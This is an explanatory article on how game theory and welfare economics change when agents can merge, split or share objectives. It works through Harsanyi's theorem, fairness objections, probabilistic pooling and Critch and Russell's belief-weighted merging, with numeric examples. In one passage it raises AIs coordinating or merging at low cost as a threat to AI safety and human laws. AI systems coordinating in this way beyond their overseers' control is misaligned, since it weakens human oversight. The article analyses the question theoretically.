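# Merging, splitting and sharing objectives: what happens to economics and game theory when agents are not fixed individuals

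## What do economics and game theory assume about who the agents are?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists use it, together with the theory of markets, to analyse bargaining, auctions, elections and competition between firms. Nearly all of their models begin with a fixed list of participants, each with lasting preferences. In practice, companies merge or spin off subsidiaries, states form federations, and a bidder in an online auction can open a second account. Since about 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have also asked what two computer programs would do if they could combine their goals and become one program.

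Fluid agency is a situation in which the number, boundaries or goals of the agents can change, partly by the agents' own choice. Results that economists proved for fixed individuals may or may not survive in it. (The phrase has an unrelated use in law, where Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, apply it to AI behaviour that is partly random, shifts with the user's input and adapts to new contexts.)

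### The standard picture

Economists use the word "agent" very broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists want game theory to apply to "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country", so they define an agent as anything whose behaviour can be accurately described as maximising a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For someone who prefers pickles to onions, it might assign 2 to pickles and 1 to onions. On this reading, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, the numbers summarise what the agent consistently acts to bring about and don't measure pleasure or any other feeling. The definition is openly circular. It also doesn't tie an agent to one body or one mind, so a firm with ten thousand employees is one agent if a single utility function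 fits what it does.

When outcomes are certain, only the order of an agent's utilities matters. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences over three options as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. For gambles, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct utilities with meaningful gaps. An agent with such utilities compares gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a sure outcome worth 4. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

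To specify a game, a theorist lists the players, the actions open to each and the utility function of each. The textbook summary in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) starts in the usual way, with a finite set of players numbered by an index *i*. The main concepts then run over that list:

- A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise its own expected utility by changing its strategy alone. If everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches alone only crashes.
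- The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no player can gain unless another loses. Any division of $10 between two people that leaves no money on the table lies on it.
- A coalition is a group of players that act together under an agreement while remaining separate agents, like oil-exporting countries that agree on production quotas.

Each definition contains the words "no player" or "separate", and each assumes the modeller has already settled who the players are, what they want and who controls which action. For example, the prices at two neighbouring petrol stations with different owners are in equilibrium if neither owner could earn more by changing only their own price. If a single owner then buys both stations, the pumps, customers and costs stay the same, but the old prices may no longer be an equilibrium, because the new owner can raise both together.

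Theorists have good reasons for holding the number of agents fixed. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Precup and Perkins (2026) grant that this keeps the mathematics simple and allows a clean study of equilibria. They also call the assumption limiting, since living beings reproduce, and businesses buy other businesses, spin off subsidiaries or close. They study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards how to act alongside other programs, but their criticism applies equally to economics.

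Some theorists have already loosened the assumption. Roger Myerson's *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* analyses games in which the players do not know how many others are playing, and applies the method to an election in which voting is costly. Under Myerson's simplifying conditions, the number of players of each type is an independent random draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts such as the calls reaching a switchboard in an hour. Evolutionary game theory lets more successful strategies spread through a population. Fluid agency goes further by letting agents decide to multiply. A voter in Myerson's model can't decide to become two voters, and in the classical evolutionary models, as Sharma and colleagues point out, growth follows automatically from differences in payoff, without any agent deciding to reproduce.

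### Merging, splitting and sharing an objective

Merging is one of several ways agents can depart from the standard picture. One agent replaces two or more others, takes control of their combined resources and pursues a compromise between their goals. Most proposals express the compromise as a weighted sum of the original agents' utility functions, where the weights set how much each agent counts.

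An agent splits when it becomes several agents that others count separately, or when it poses as several. Suppose a trustee divides $90 equally among three claimants, who get $30 each. If one claimant registers twice, the trustee divides the money four ways, and that claimant collects two shares of $22.50, or $45.

Agents can also share an objective while making decisions separately. Each gives some weight to the other's utility or to a common goal. For example, two parents may want the same thing for a sick child but still have to decide, from different offices, who leaves work early.

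Two agents who sign a contract still have separate utility functions, and either will break the terms if it does better by breaking them than by keeping them. Contracts therefore need courts, deposits or reputations to back them. A complete merger leaves only one agent, so there is no second party who could cheat.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared the overhead costs of trading and merging in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list. Two corporations that trade have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own aims instead of the owners'. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions,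 checking during its construction that it would do so, and then handing over all their information and assets. Dai thought this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. The message doesn't prove this claim, and much of the proposal depends on it.

People have only approximated a full merger of agents. When two companies merge, one board controls what two boards controlled before, but the staff keep their own careers and often their old loyalties. The marriage of Isabella of Castile and Ferdinand of Aragon in 1469 brought two crowns into one family, while each kingdom kept its own laws and assemblies. Federations typically pool an army and a currency but leave much else to the member states, and members sometimes try to secede, as eleven American states did in 1860 and 1861. All of these arrangements remain partly contracts, because the original parties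 survive inside the new body with aims of their own.

Dai soon found a difficulty with the AI version. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, posted in September 2008, Dai showed that one of two AIs may have good reason to refuse a merger into a standard expected-utility agent, even when both would accept a merger into some other kind of agent. Dai argued that theorists had created standard decision theory for individuals, whereas a merged AI has to represent a group. Much of the discussion on the forum LessWrong around 2009 concerned enforcement, or how two programs could hand control to a jointly built successor without either one holding back. In 2019 Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, treating it as likely that AIs could merge and asking what this would mean for AI safety and the survival of human laws.

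### A dilemma that disappears

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case for such ideas. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran it as an experiment in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. Each player either cooperates (stays silent) or defects (confesses). In the version below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

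| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting either way, and so does Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because neither player can enforce the promise. Letting Column move after seeing Row's choice doesn't help either, because if Row cooperated, Column would still defect to get 5 instead of 3. Row foresees this and defects.

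Ordinary trade can have the same structure. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each prefers the other's cap to their own, but would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, although both would gain from swapping. Markets need some way to overcome this problem, such as contract law.

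Now suppose that both players want to maximise the sum of the two payoffs. Each then values mutual cooperation at 6, mutual defection at 2, and any outcome where only one player cooperates at 5. By cooperating, Row gets 6 instead of 5 if Column cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if Column defects. Cooperation is better in both cases, so the dilemma disappears. A merged agent that controls both moves reaches the same result with less reasoning, because it only has to pick the outcome worth 6.

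The dilemma in the worked case disappears because the two players have the same objective, and kindness alone would not have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one who cares only about feeding hungry children in Calcutta and another who cares only about feeding those in Bogotá. Both are entirely unselfish, but because they want different things, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma over which city to nominate for aid.

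Two agents with a common objective don't always do as well as a single merged agent. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for selfish players, but the payoffs now sum to 6 if both cooperate, 7 if only one defects and 2 if both defect. A merged agent has one player defect, and it can toss a coin over who gets the 7, which gives each original player 3.5 on average. Two separate agents that both want the highest sum have a coordination problem, because exactly one of them must defect. If they can't communicate, both may defect and get a total of 2.

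Game theorists commonly object that changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma doesn't solve it, because the payoffs are part of what defines the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against philosophers who think rational players would cooperate: such players would be getting out of the game by "turning themselves into different agents". This criticism of those philosophers seems right. But some agents might really be able to turn themselves into different agents, and game theory ought to be able to analyse the choice of whether to do so.

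Suppose each player decides privately whether to adopt the sum of both payoffs as its goal, and judges that decision by its original payoffs. If both adopt the sum, they cooperate and get 3 each. If only Row adopts it, Row cooperates and gets 0, while Column defects and gets 5. If neither does, they get 1 each. These are the payoffs in the original table, so choosing whether to adopt the sum is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player would like the other to adopt the sum but would rather not adopt it itself.

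The players can solve this by making the change conditional, so that it takes effect for both or for neither. A player who agrees then gets 3 if the other also agrees and 1 if not, while a player who refuses always gets 1. But someone or something has to guarantee the condition. In his 2008 message about trading and merging, Dai conceded that minds unable to merge could get the same benefit by rewriting their own goals, if the agreement could be verified and enforced, for example by a trusted third party.

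The terms of the merger also need settling, because "maximise the sum" does not define a single objective. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Column's original payoffs by ten changes nothing about what Column wants. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 30 = 33, but the cell in which Row cooperates and Column defects is worth 0 + 50 = 50. An agent that maximises this sum will choose that cell, leaving Row with 0 when refusing to merge would have brought 1. Weighting Column's new payoffs by one tenth restores the original answer, but neither player's preferences determine that weight. The players have to agree on it, and Row has good reason to refuse a merger whose weight would leave it worse off than not merging.

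## What does a merged agent maximise?

The main argument that a merged agent should maximise a weighted sum of the original agents' utilities comes from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi asked how a society should rank policies with uncertain results when its members rank them differently.

### Harsanyi's theorem

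The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Each member ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The members and the group all use the same probabilities.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If at least one member prefers a gamble and nobody disprefers it, the group prefers it too.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with every weight above zero:

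U(group) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

According to *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992), Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but others have since published rigorous ones. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so merging agents would have to bargain over them.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves a two-person case using fruit. The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple has utility 0.6 for her. By the same method, a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. The group assigns utility 1 to both getting bananas and 0 to both getting coconuts. Suppose it also assigns 0.7 to Ann getting a banana and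 Bob a coconut, and 0.3 to the reverse. How much should it value Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry?

Consider two ways of using a fair coin. In the matched toss, if the coin lands heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry, and if it lands tails, each gets a coconut. In the split toss, if the coin lands heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, and if it lands tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too.

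Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so an apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the group. A coconut for Ann with a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The split toss gives each of these outcomes half the time, so it is worth half of 0.42 + 0.15, or 0.285. The matched toss must be worth the same. Half the time it gives both of them coconuts, which are worth nothing, so the apple and strawberry together must be worth twice 0.285, or 0.57, which is 0.7 times Ann's utility plus 0.3 times Bob's.

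This argument only works if Ann and Bob agree that the coin is fair. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are settled, to uncertainty, where people may judge them differently.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The standard objection, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it, following the philosopher John Broome, is that the utility numbers only represent rankings of gambles and may not measure anyone's well-being. This objection matters a great deal for ethics but hardly at all for mergers, because a merging agent wants the new agent to serve its preferences, whether or not they reflect its well-being.

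### The geometric version

The same result can be shown on a graph. Each gamble is a point, with the first agent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. Since the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever both members are, its ranking depends only on where the points lie.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after mixing the same chance of some third gamble into both. So if the group is indifferent between two points, it is also indifferent between them and every point on the straight line joining them. The group's indifference curves are therefore straight lines, and the axiom also makes them parallel. They slope downwards because the group respects unanimity. Parallel, downward-sloping straight lines are the lines along which a weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ stays constant.

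A related argument does not assume that the group has expected-utility preferences, or any preferences at all. Suppose two agents can carry out one of three joint projects, worth (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10) to them. By drawing lots between projects, they can reach any point in the triangle with those corners. Drawing lots always makes the set of reachable points convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At any point on the Pareto frontier of a convex set, a straight line can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a weight for each agent, and the point has the highest weighted sum of the agents' payoffs with these weights.

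In the example, an agent that gives each utility a weight of 0.5 scores the three projects 5, 7 and 5, and picks (7, 7). It picks (7, 7) for any weight on the first agent's utility between 0.3 and 0.7, so the parties don't need to agree on an exact weight. Above 0.7 it picks (10, 0). At exactly 0.7, (10, 0) and (7, 7) tie, along with every lottery between them.

This gives agents a practical reason to merge into a weighted-sum maximiser. If a proposed merger leads to a point inside the frontier, some other merger would be better for both, so they should keep negotiating until they reach the frontier. Any point on the frontier that they settle on maximises some weighted sum. But on a flat stretch of the frontier, neighbouring points also maximise the same sum.

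### Dividing ten cakes

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used such a flat stretch to argue that weighted sums make poor compromises. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes, and each has a utility proportional to the amount of cake they get. No choice of weights makes the merged agent prefer five each. If it gives Alice a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, each cake adds 0.6 to its total by going to Alice and 0.4 by going to Bob, so Alice gets all ten. If Bob's weight is higher, he gets all ten. With weights of 0.5 each, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent, and anyone could get it to send all the cakes to one side by offering the smallest inducement.

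Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes. Ngo objected that the pair would then not be acting as an expected utility maximiser, which never ranks a lottery between two options above both of them. The loser would also have a strong incentive to back out.

Commenters on LessWrong thought the example proved less than it seemed to. If Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she has no reason to mind an all-or-nothing gamble, and may do better with one. Suppose the merged agent has $100, and each cake costs $5 for one of the two and $10 for the other, with an even chance of who is cheaper to serve. If the agent spends $50 on each, Alice gets ten cakes or five, an average of 7.5. If it weights them equally and spends everything on whoever is cheaper to serve, Alice gets twenty cakes or none, an average of 10. The same is true for Bob, so both should prefer the second agent, even though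 it leaves each of them with nothing half the time. Most people would dislike that deal, but most also care much less about their twentieth cake than their first, so their utility isn't proportional to cake.

Diminishing returns of that kind bend the frontier outwards, so a weighted sum gives sensible divisions. If each agent's utility is the square root of its number of cakes, equal weights give five each. Doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. Every division is the best one for some pair of weights. Commenters expected realistic agents, whose preferences are more complicated than valuing every extra cake equally, to have curved frontiers like this one.

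Some goals don't have diminishing returns, though. In the 2008 message about mergers and rationality, Dai imagined one AI that gets utility 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that gets utility 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. Splitting the universe evenly satisfies neither. If the merged agent weights the two goals equally and has a 95% chance of succeeding at paperclips and a 94% chance at staples, it will make only paperclips. A staple AI that knew these figures in advance would refuse the merger, even if the alternative was a war that could ruin them both.

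For cases like these, commenters proposed tossing the coin before merging. The AIs hand their resources to a mechanism both trust, which tosses a coin (weighted, if they agreed on unequal odds) and then builds an agent that pursues the winner's goal. Each AI has the same expected utility as at the agreed point on the flat stretch, and the resulting agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

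Ngo accepted much of this but replied that the scheme breaks down if bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Harsanyi's theorem requires one weighted sum, not a lottery over several. Alice and Bob might also want the merged agent to keep caring about fairness between them, which no weighted sum of their utilities can express. That makes merging risky when they can't foresee every situation the new agent will face. In the $100 example, equal weights looked fair because either of them might turn out to be cheaper to satisfy. If Bob's cakes then always cost less, Alice never gets anything. Ngo would rather agents agreed on decision procedures than on a fixed objective.

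I think the coin toss is a good answer to the original example, because the toss happens before the merged agent exists. The worry about backing out also has less force against a complete merger, since no separate loser remains who could back out. Ngo's point about unforeseen situations is harder to answer. The frontier argument depends on the parties knowing which outcomes they can reach, and weights that suit those outcomes may work very badly for other outcomes.

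### The fairness objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued that a group can have good reason to prefer a lottery to either of its sure outcomes. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) illustrate this argument with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin.

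| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for the kidney | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 2 gets it |
| Give it to Patient 1 | Patient 1 gets it | Patient 1 gets it |

Patient 1 getting the kidney is exactly as good as Patient 2 getting it, so tossing the coin leads to an outcome just as good as not tossing it, whichever way it lands. Two such options must be equally good overall according to a principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance, which any group that maximises expected utility obeys. A weighted sum with equal weights gives both options a score of 0.5. Someone who thinks the toss is better has to reject State Dominance, and with it the assumption that the group maximises expected utility.

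Broome replies that we should describe the outcomes more fully. If a fair procedure matters, then "Patient 2 gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Patient 2 gets the kidney by decree" are different outcomes with different values, and preferring the toss breaks no axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether anyone can do so without contradiction. In a merger, the redescription works if Alice and Bob care how they are treated, because their utility functions then include it. But if they only want cake, a fair toss adds nothing to either utility, and the merged agent would be valuing something that neither of them values.

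Epstein and Segal took the other route and dropped the independence axiom for the group, while keeping it for the members and keeping respect for unanimity. In its place they assumed that when the group is indifferent between two options over which its members disagree, it strictly prefers a fifty-fifty lottery between them. They also assumed that it is indifferent between, say, a 30–70 lottery and a 70–30 lottery over two such options. With a continuity condition, these assumptions imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. One such function is

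W = U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂

Giving the kidney to Patient 1 scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. A fair toss gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. A two-to-one toss scores about 1.22, so the fair toss is best.

Once the coin has landed, this rule can favour tossing it again. If Patient 2 wins, giving Patient 2 the kidney scores only 1, while another toss would score 1.25. A hospital that reapplied the formula after every toss would never hand over the kidney, so it has to stick to the result to benefit from the lottery.

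The researcher Scott Garrabrant defends groups that stick to their plans in this way, and rejects the independence axiom for that reason. In his example, a married couple is choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to take the job if it comes and otherwise move to Atlanta, since the plan already favours Bob so much. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their choice between Atlanta and Boston, which the independence axiom forbids.

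Garrabrant's proposed rule takes a geometric average across the members' expected utilities where Harsanyi's takes a weighted sum. For two members who count equally, this amounts to choosing the plan with the highest product. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Without the job, Boston has a higher product than Atlanta, 9 compared with 6. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected 3.6 and Bob 8.2, a product of about 29.5. Falling back on Boston gives them 3.0 and 8.6, a product of 25.8, so the rule now favours Atlanta.

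The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. They choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback, the job falls through, and a stranger offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. If they act on their old preference for Boston, they pay for a change they could have had for nothing. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse the offer, because they are following a policy they chose before they knew whether the job would come through. One critic replies that Bob could instead pay Alice to accept Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant's example assumes that no efficient payment is possible for so large a decision.

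Harsanyi's theorem is still valid, but it applies only to groups that meet its conditions, and Diamond and Garrabrant deny one of its premises, that the group itself obeys the independence axiom. The frontier argument doesn't need that premise. Any rule that respects unanimity between whole plans, including Epstein and Segal's formula, picks a plan on the frontier, and that plan maximises some weighted sum.

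An agent that adds the married couple's utilities scores California at 13, Atlanta at 7 and Boston at 6. It would take the job if offered and otherwise choose Atlanta, as the couple planned, and no stranger could extract money from it. If California had never been possible, the couple would have wanted Boston, and an agent that counts Bob's utility twice would choose it, by 9 to 8. The couple can therefore express their concern for fairness in the weights they choose before merging, as long as they know what might happen. In the kidney case the frontier is flat, and no weights make the merged agent strictly prefer the toss, so the parties would have to toss first and merge afterwards.

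### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but changes what the merged agent does with it. The paper models an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes the agent favours. The agent's behaviour is a random draw from that distribution, and an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. The model is intended for neural networks such as language models, which assign a probability to every possible next piece of text and learn by raising the log-probability of the text in their training data.

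There are two standard ways to combine such agents, using weights β₁, β₂ and so on that add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …

Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, with the weights as exponents, and divides by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so taking a weighted sum of the members' utilities and turning it back into a distribution gives logarithmic pooling. The pooled distribution maximises the weighted sum of expected utilities plus its own entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The entropy term stops the distribution from putting all its probability on the single best outcome.

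This makes the cake problem less severe. Suppose each cake is worth one unit of utility and the cakes stay whole. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice now gets all ten cakes only about 20% of the time, and gets 6.9 on average. But the rule doesn't guarantee fairness, because at equal weights all eleven divisions are equally likely, including the two that leave one side with nothing.

Lee and colleagues then ask when pooling benefits every member, meaning that each member's expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. They prove that linear pooling can never make every member strictly better off. It amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can leave the others worse off. Logarithmic pooling can't do it either if there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose Alice chooses Italian food over sushi 60% of the time, and Bob does so 90% of the time.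 With equal weights, the pool chooses Italian about 79% of the time. Alice gains because she gets Italian, her favourite, more often, but Bob loses. If their favourites differ, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, all the members can gain. The example below applies a construction from the paper to a choice of dinner, again with equal weights.

| | Italian | Sushi | Curry | Alice's expected utility |
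|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
| Bob alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.79 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |

Alice and Bob both like Italian best, and each occasionally chooses a cuisine that the other almost never does. Multiplying their probabilities nearly eliminates those two cuisines and makes Italian more likely, so each person's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20. Linear pooling instead lowers it to −0.56, because each gets the other's occasional choice about 5% of the time.

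Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one member loses under any choice of positive weights. When an agent that benefits from pooling is itself a pool of smaller agents, some of those smaller agents may still be worse off.

These results measure a member's gain against a situation in which its own distribution decides everything. This is an unusual standard, because agents considering a merger usually face rivals who will resist them. Two AIs on the brink of a destructive war could both gain from pooling, compared with fighting, even if there were only two possible outcomes. The standard is undemanding in another respect, because an agent alone picks at random instead of choosing its favourite. Alice could do better than the logarithmic pool without Bob's help by eating Italian every night.

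## What if the merging agents disagree about the facts or about the future?

Harsanyi's theorem requires the members and the group to use the same probabilities, but merging agents often use different ones. Two mining companies may disagree about how much ore a site holds, and two countries about how fast the climate will warm. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that such disagreements change what a merged agent should maximise. It describes a machine that two owners build to act for both of them, but the same mathematics applies to a complete merger.

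### The coloured cake

Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot will decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

The robot could cut the cake in half, which gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Or they could tell the robot in advance to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice thinks this plan gives her a 90% chance of 30, which is worth 27. Bob, who expects green, also values the plan at 27, so both prefer it to sharing.

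A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Suppose it gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it scores 20. So, whatever the cake's colour, Alice gets everything if r is above two thirds, Bob gets everything if r is below one third, and the robot cuts the cake if r is in between. At exactly two thirds, giving Alice everything ties with cutting, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but then Bob never gets more than half. With any fixed weights, at least one of the two people expects less than 27.

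The right weights come from scoring whole plans before the cake arrives. Let A(red) be Alice's utility from what the plan gives her if the cake is red, and so on for the other cases. If both count equally, a plan scores

0.5 × [0.9 × A(red) + 0.1 × A(green)] + 0.5 × [0.1 × B(red) + 0.9 × B(green)]

The terms for a red cake are 0.45 × A(red) + 0.05 × B(red), so if the cake is red, the robot should count Alice's utility nine times as heavily as Bob's. If it is green, the robot should do the reverse. For a red cake, with weights of 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3.

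### The general rule

Critch and Russell prove that the same thing happens over any number of steps. A plan is on the Pareto frontier exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

Here P₁(observations) is the probability, under the first party's original beliefs, of everything the agent has since observed, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility from the action, calculated with that party's own beliefs. Because the agent judges what is good for each party by that party's beliefs, it never has to settle on one view of the world. It shifts weight towards whichever party predicted better. If the two parties always assign the same probabilities, the ratio of the weights never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

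Mild disagreements may change nothing. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut it. Both would prefer this, because awarding the cake by colour would now be worth only 18 to each. But small disagreements add up. Suppose the agent makes ten observations, and each time Alice gives 60% to one result and Bob gives it 40%. If the result Alice thought more likely occurs seven times, equal starting weights become about 5 to 1 in her favour. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all its influence.

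The rule works like a bet in which the stake is influence over the merged agent. Critch and Russell compare it to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else either of them will do, but whoever holds the money needs it to know whom to pay. Alice gives up influence in the future she thinks unlikely in exchange for more in the one she expects, and Bob, who expects the other future, takes the other side of the trade. If the agent leaves any trade unmade that both would accept, there is another plan that both would prefer.

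In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent that follows the rule as it moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. The first owner wants it to reach one square and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach a different square and believes that one move in five slips in an unintended direction. When every move succeeded, the agent set off towards the second owner's square, but after eight moves it turned towards the first owner's. Under the second owner's beliefs, those eight successes had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold in the first owner's favour. On a slippery lake, the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for the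 second owner's square.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step. In the first run, the second owner's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. An owner who could still withdraw would be tempted to do so at that point.

### Is the merged agent still a standard one?

In a formal sense it is. The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin, weighted by the starting weights. Heads means that the world works as Alice thinks and that her utility is the right one to pursue, and tails means the same for Bob. An ordinary expected utility maximiser that can't see the coin behaves exactly as the rule requires. When it sees a red cake, it raises its probability of heads from 50% to 90%, by Bayes' rule.

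The coin is imaginary, and it makes the weight given to Alice's wishes depend on whether she is right about cakes, even though being right doesn't make her wishes more important. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) acknowledged that many people would call this a confusion of facts with values, but speculated that a person whose mind combined several outlooks in this way might experience a shift in the weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

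Wei Dai has suggested that AIs might avoid the problem by using decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents that use the procedure always merge into another agent that uses it. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory might qualify, leaving aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, but hadn't given the question much thought. An updateless agent chooses a complete plan using its original beliefs, then follows the plan without reconsidering it as it learns more.

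The cake example partly supports this. With fixed equal weights on the expected utilities of whole plans, awarding the cake by colour scores 27 and always sharing it scores 20, so an updateless robot awards it by colour without ever adjusting the weights. But Alice still gets the whole cake if it is red, so Dai's suggestion makes the description of the merged agent tidier without changing its behaviour.

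### Stubborn or dishonest partners

The theorem assumes that when the two parties create the agent, they know the plan and each other's beliefs, and still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. Critch and Russell call this assumption critical, and it is a strong one. If Alice knows that Bob has seen the bakery's order book, she should move towards his view before betting against him. Critch suggested that she might accept a lower starting weight in exchange for his information, but had no procedure for doing this.

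The parties also have to report their beliefs truthfully. In the NIPS reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer thought the rule removes the incentive to lie, because an owner gains by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch had listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and the cake example shows why. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob reports honestly, and Alice pretends to think red and green equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are 5 to 1 in her favour and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her share of the weight is 36% instead of 10%, just enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs, the lie raises her expected utility from 27 to 29. By Bob's beliefs, his expected utility is only 18, less than if he had insisted on sharing.

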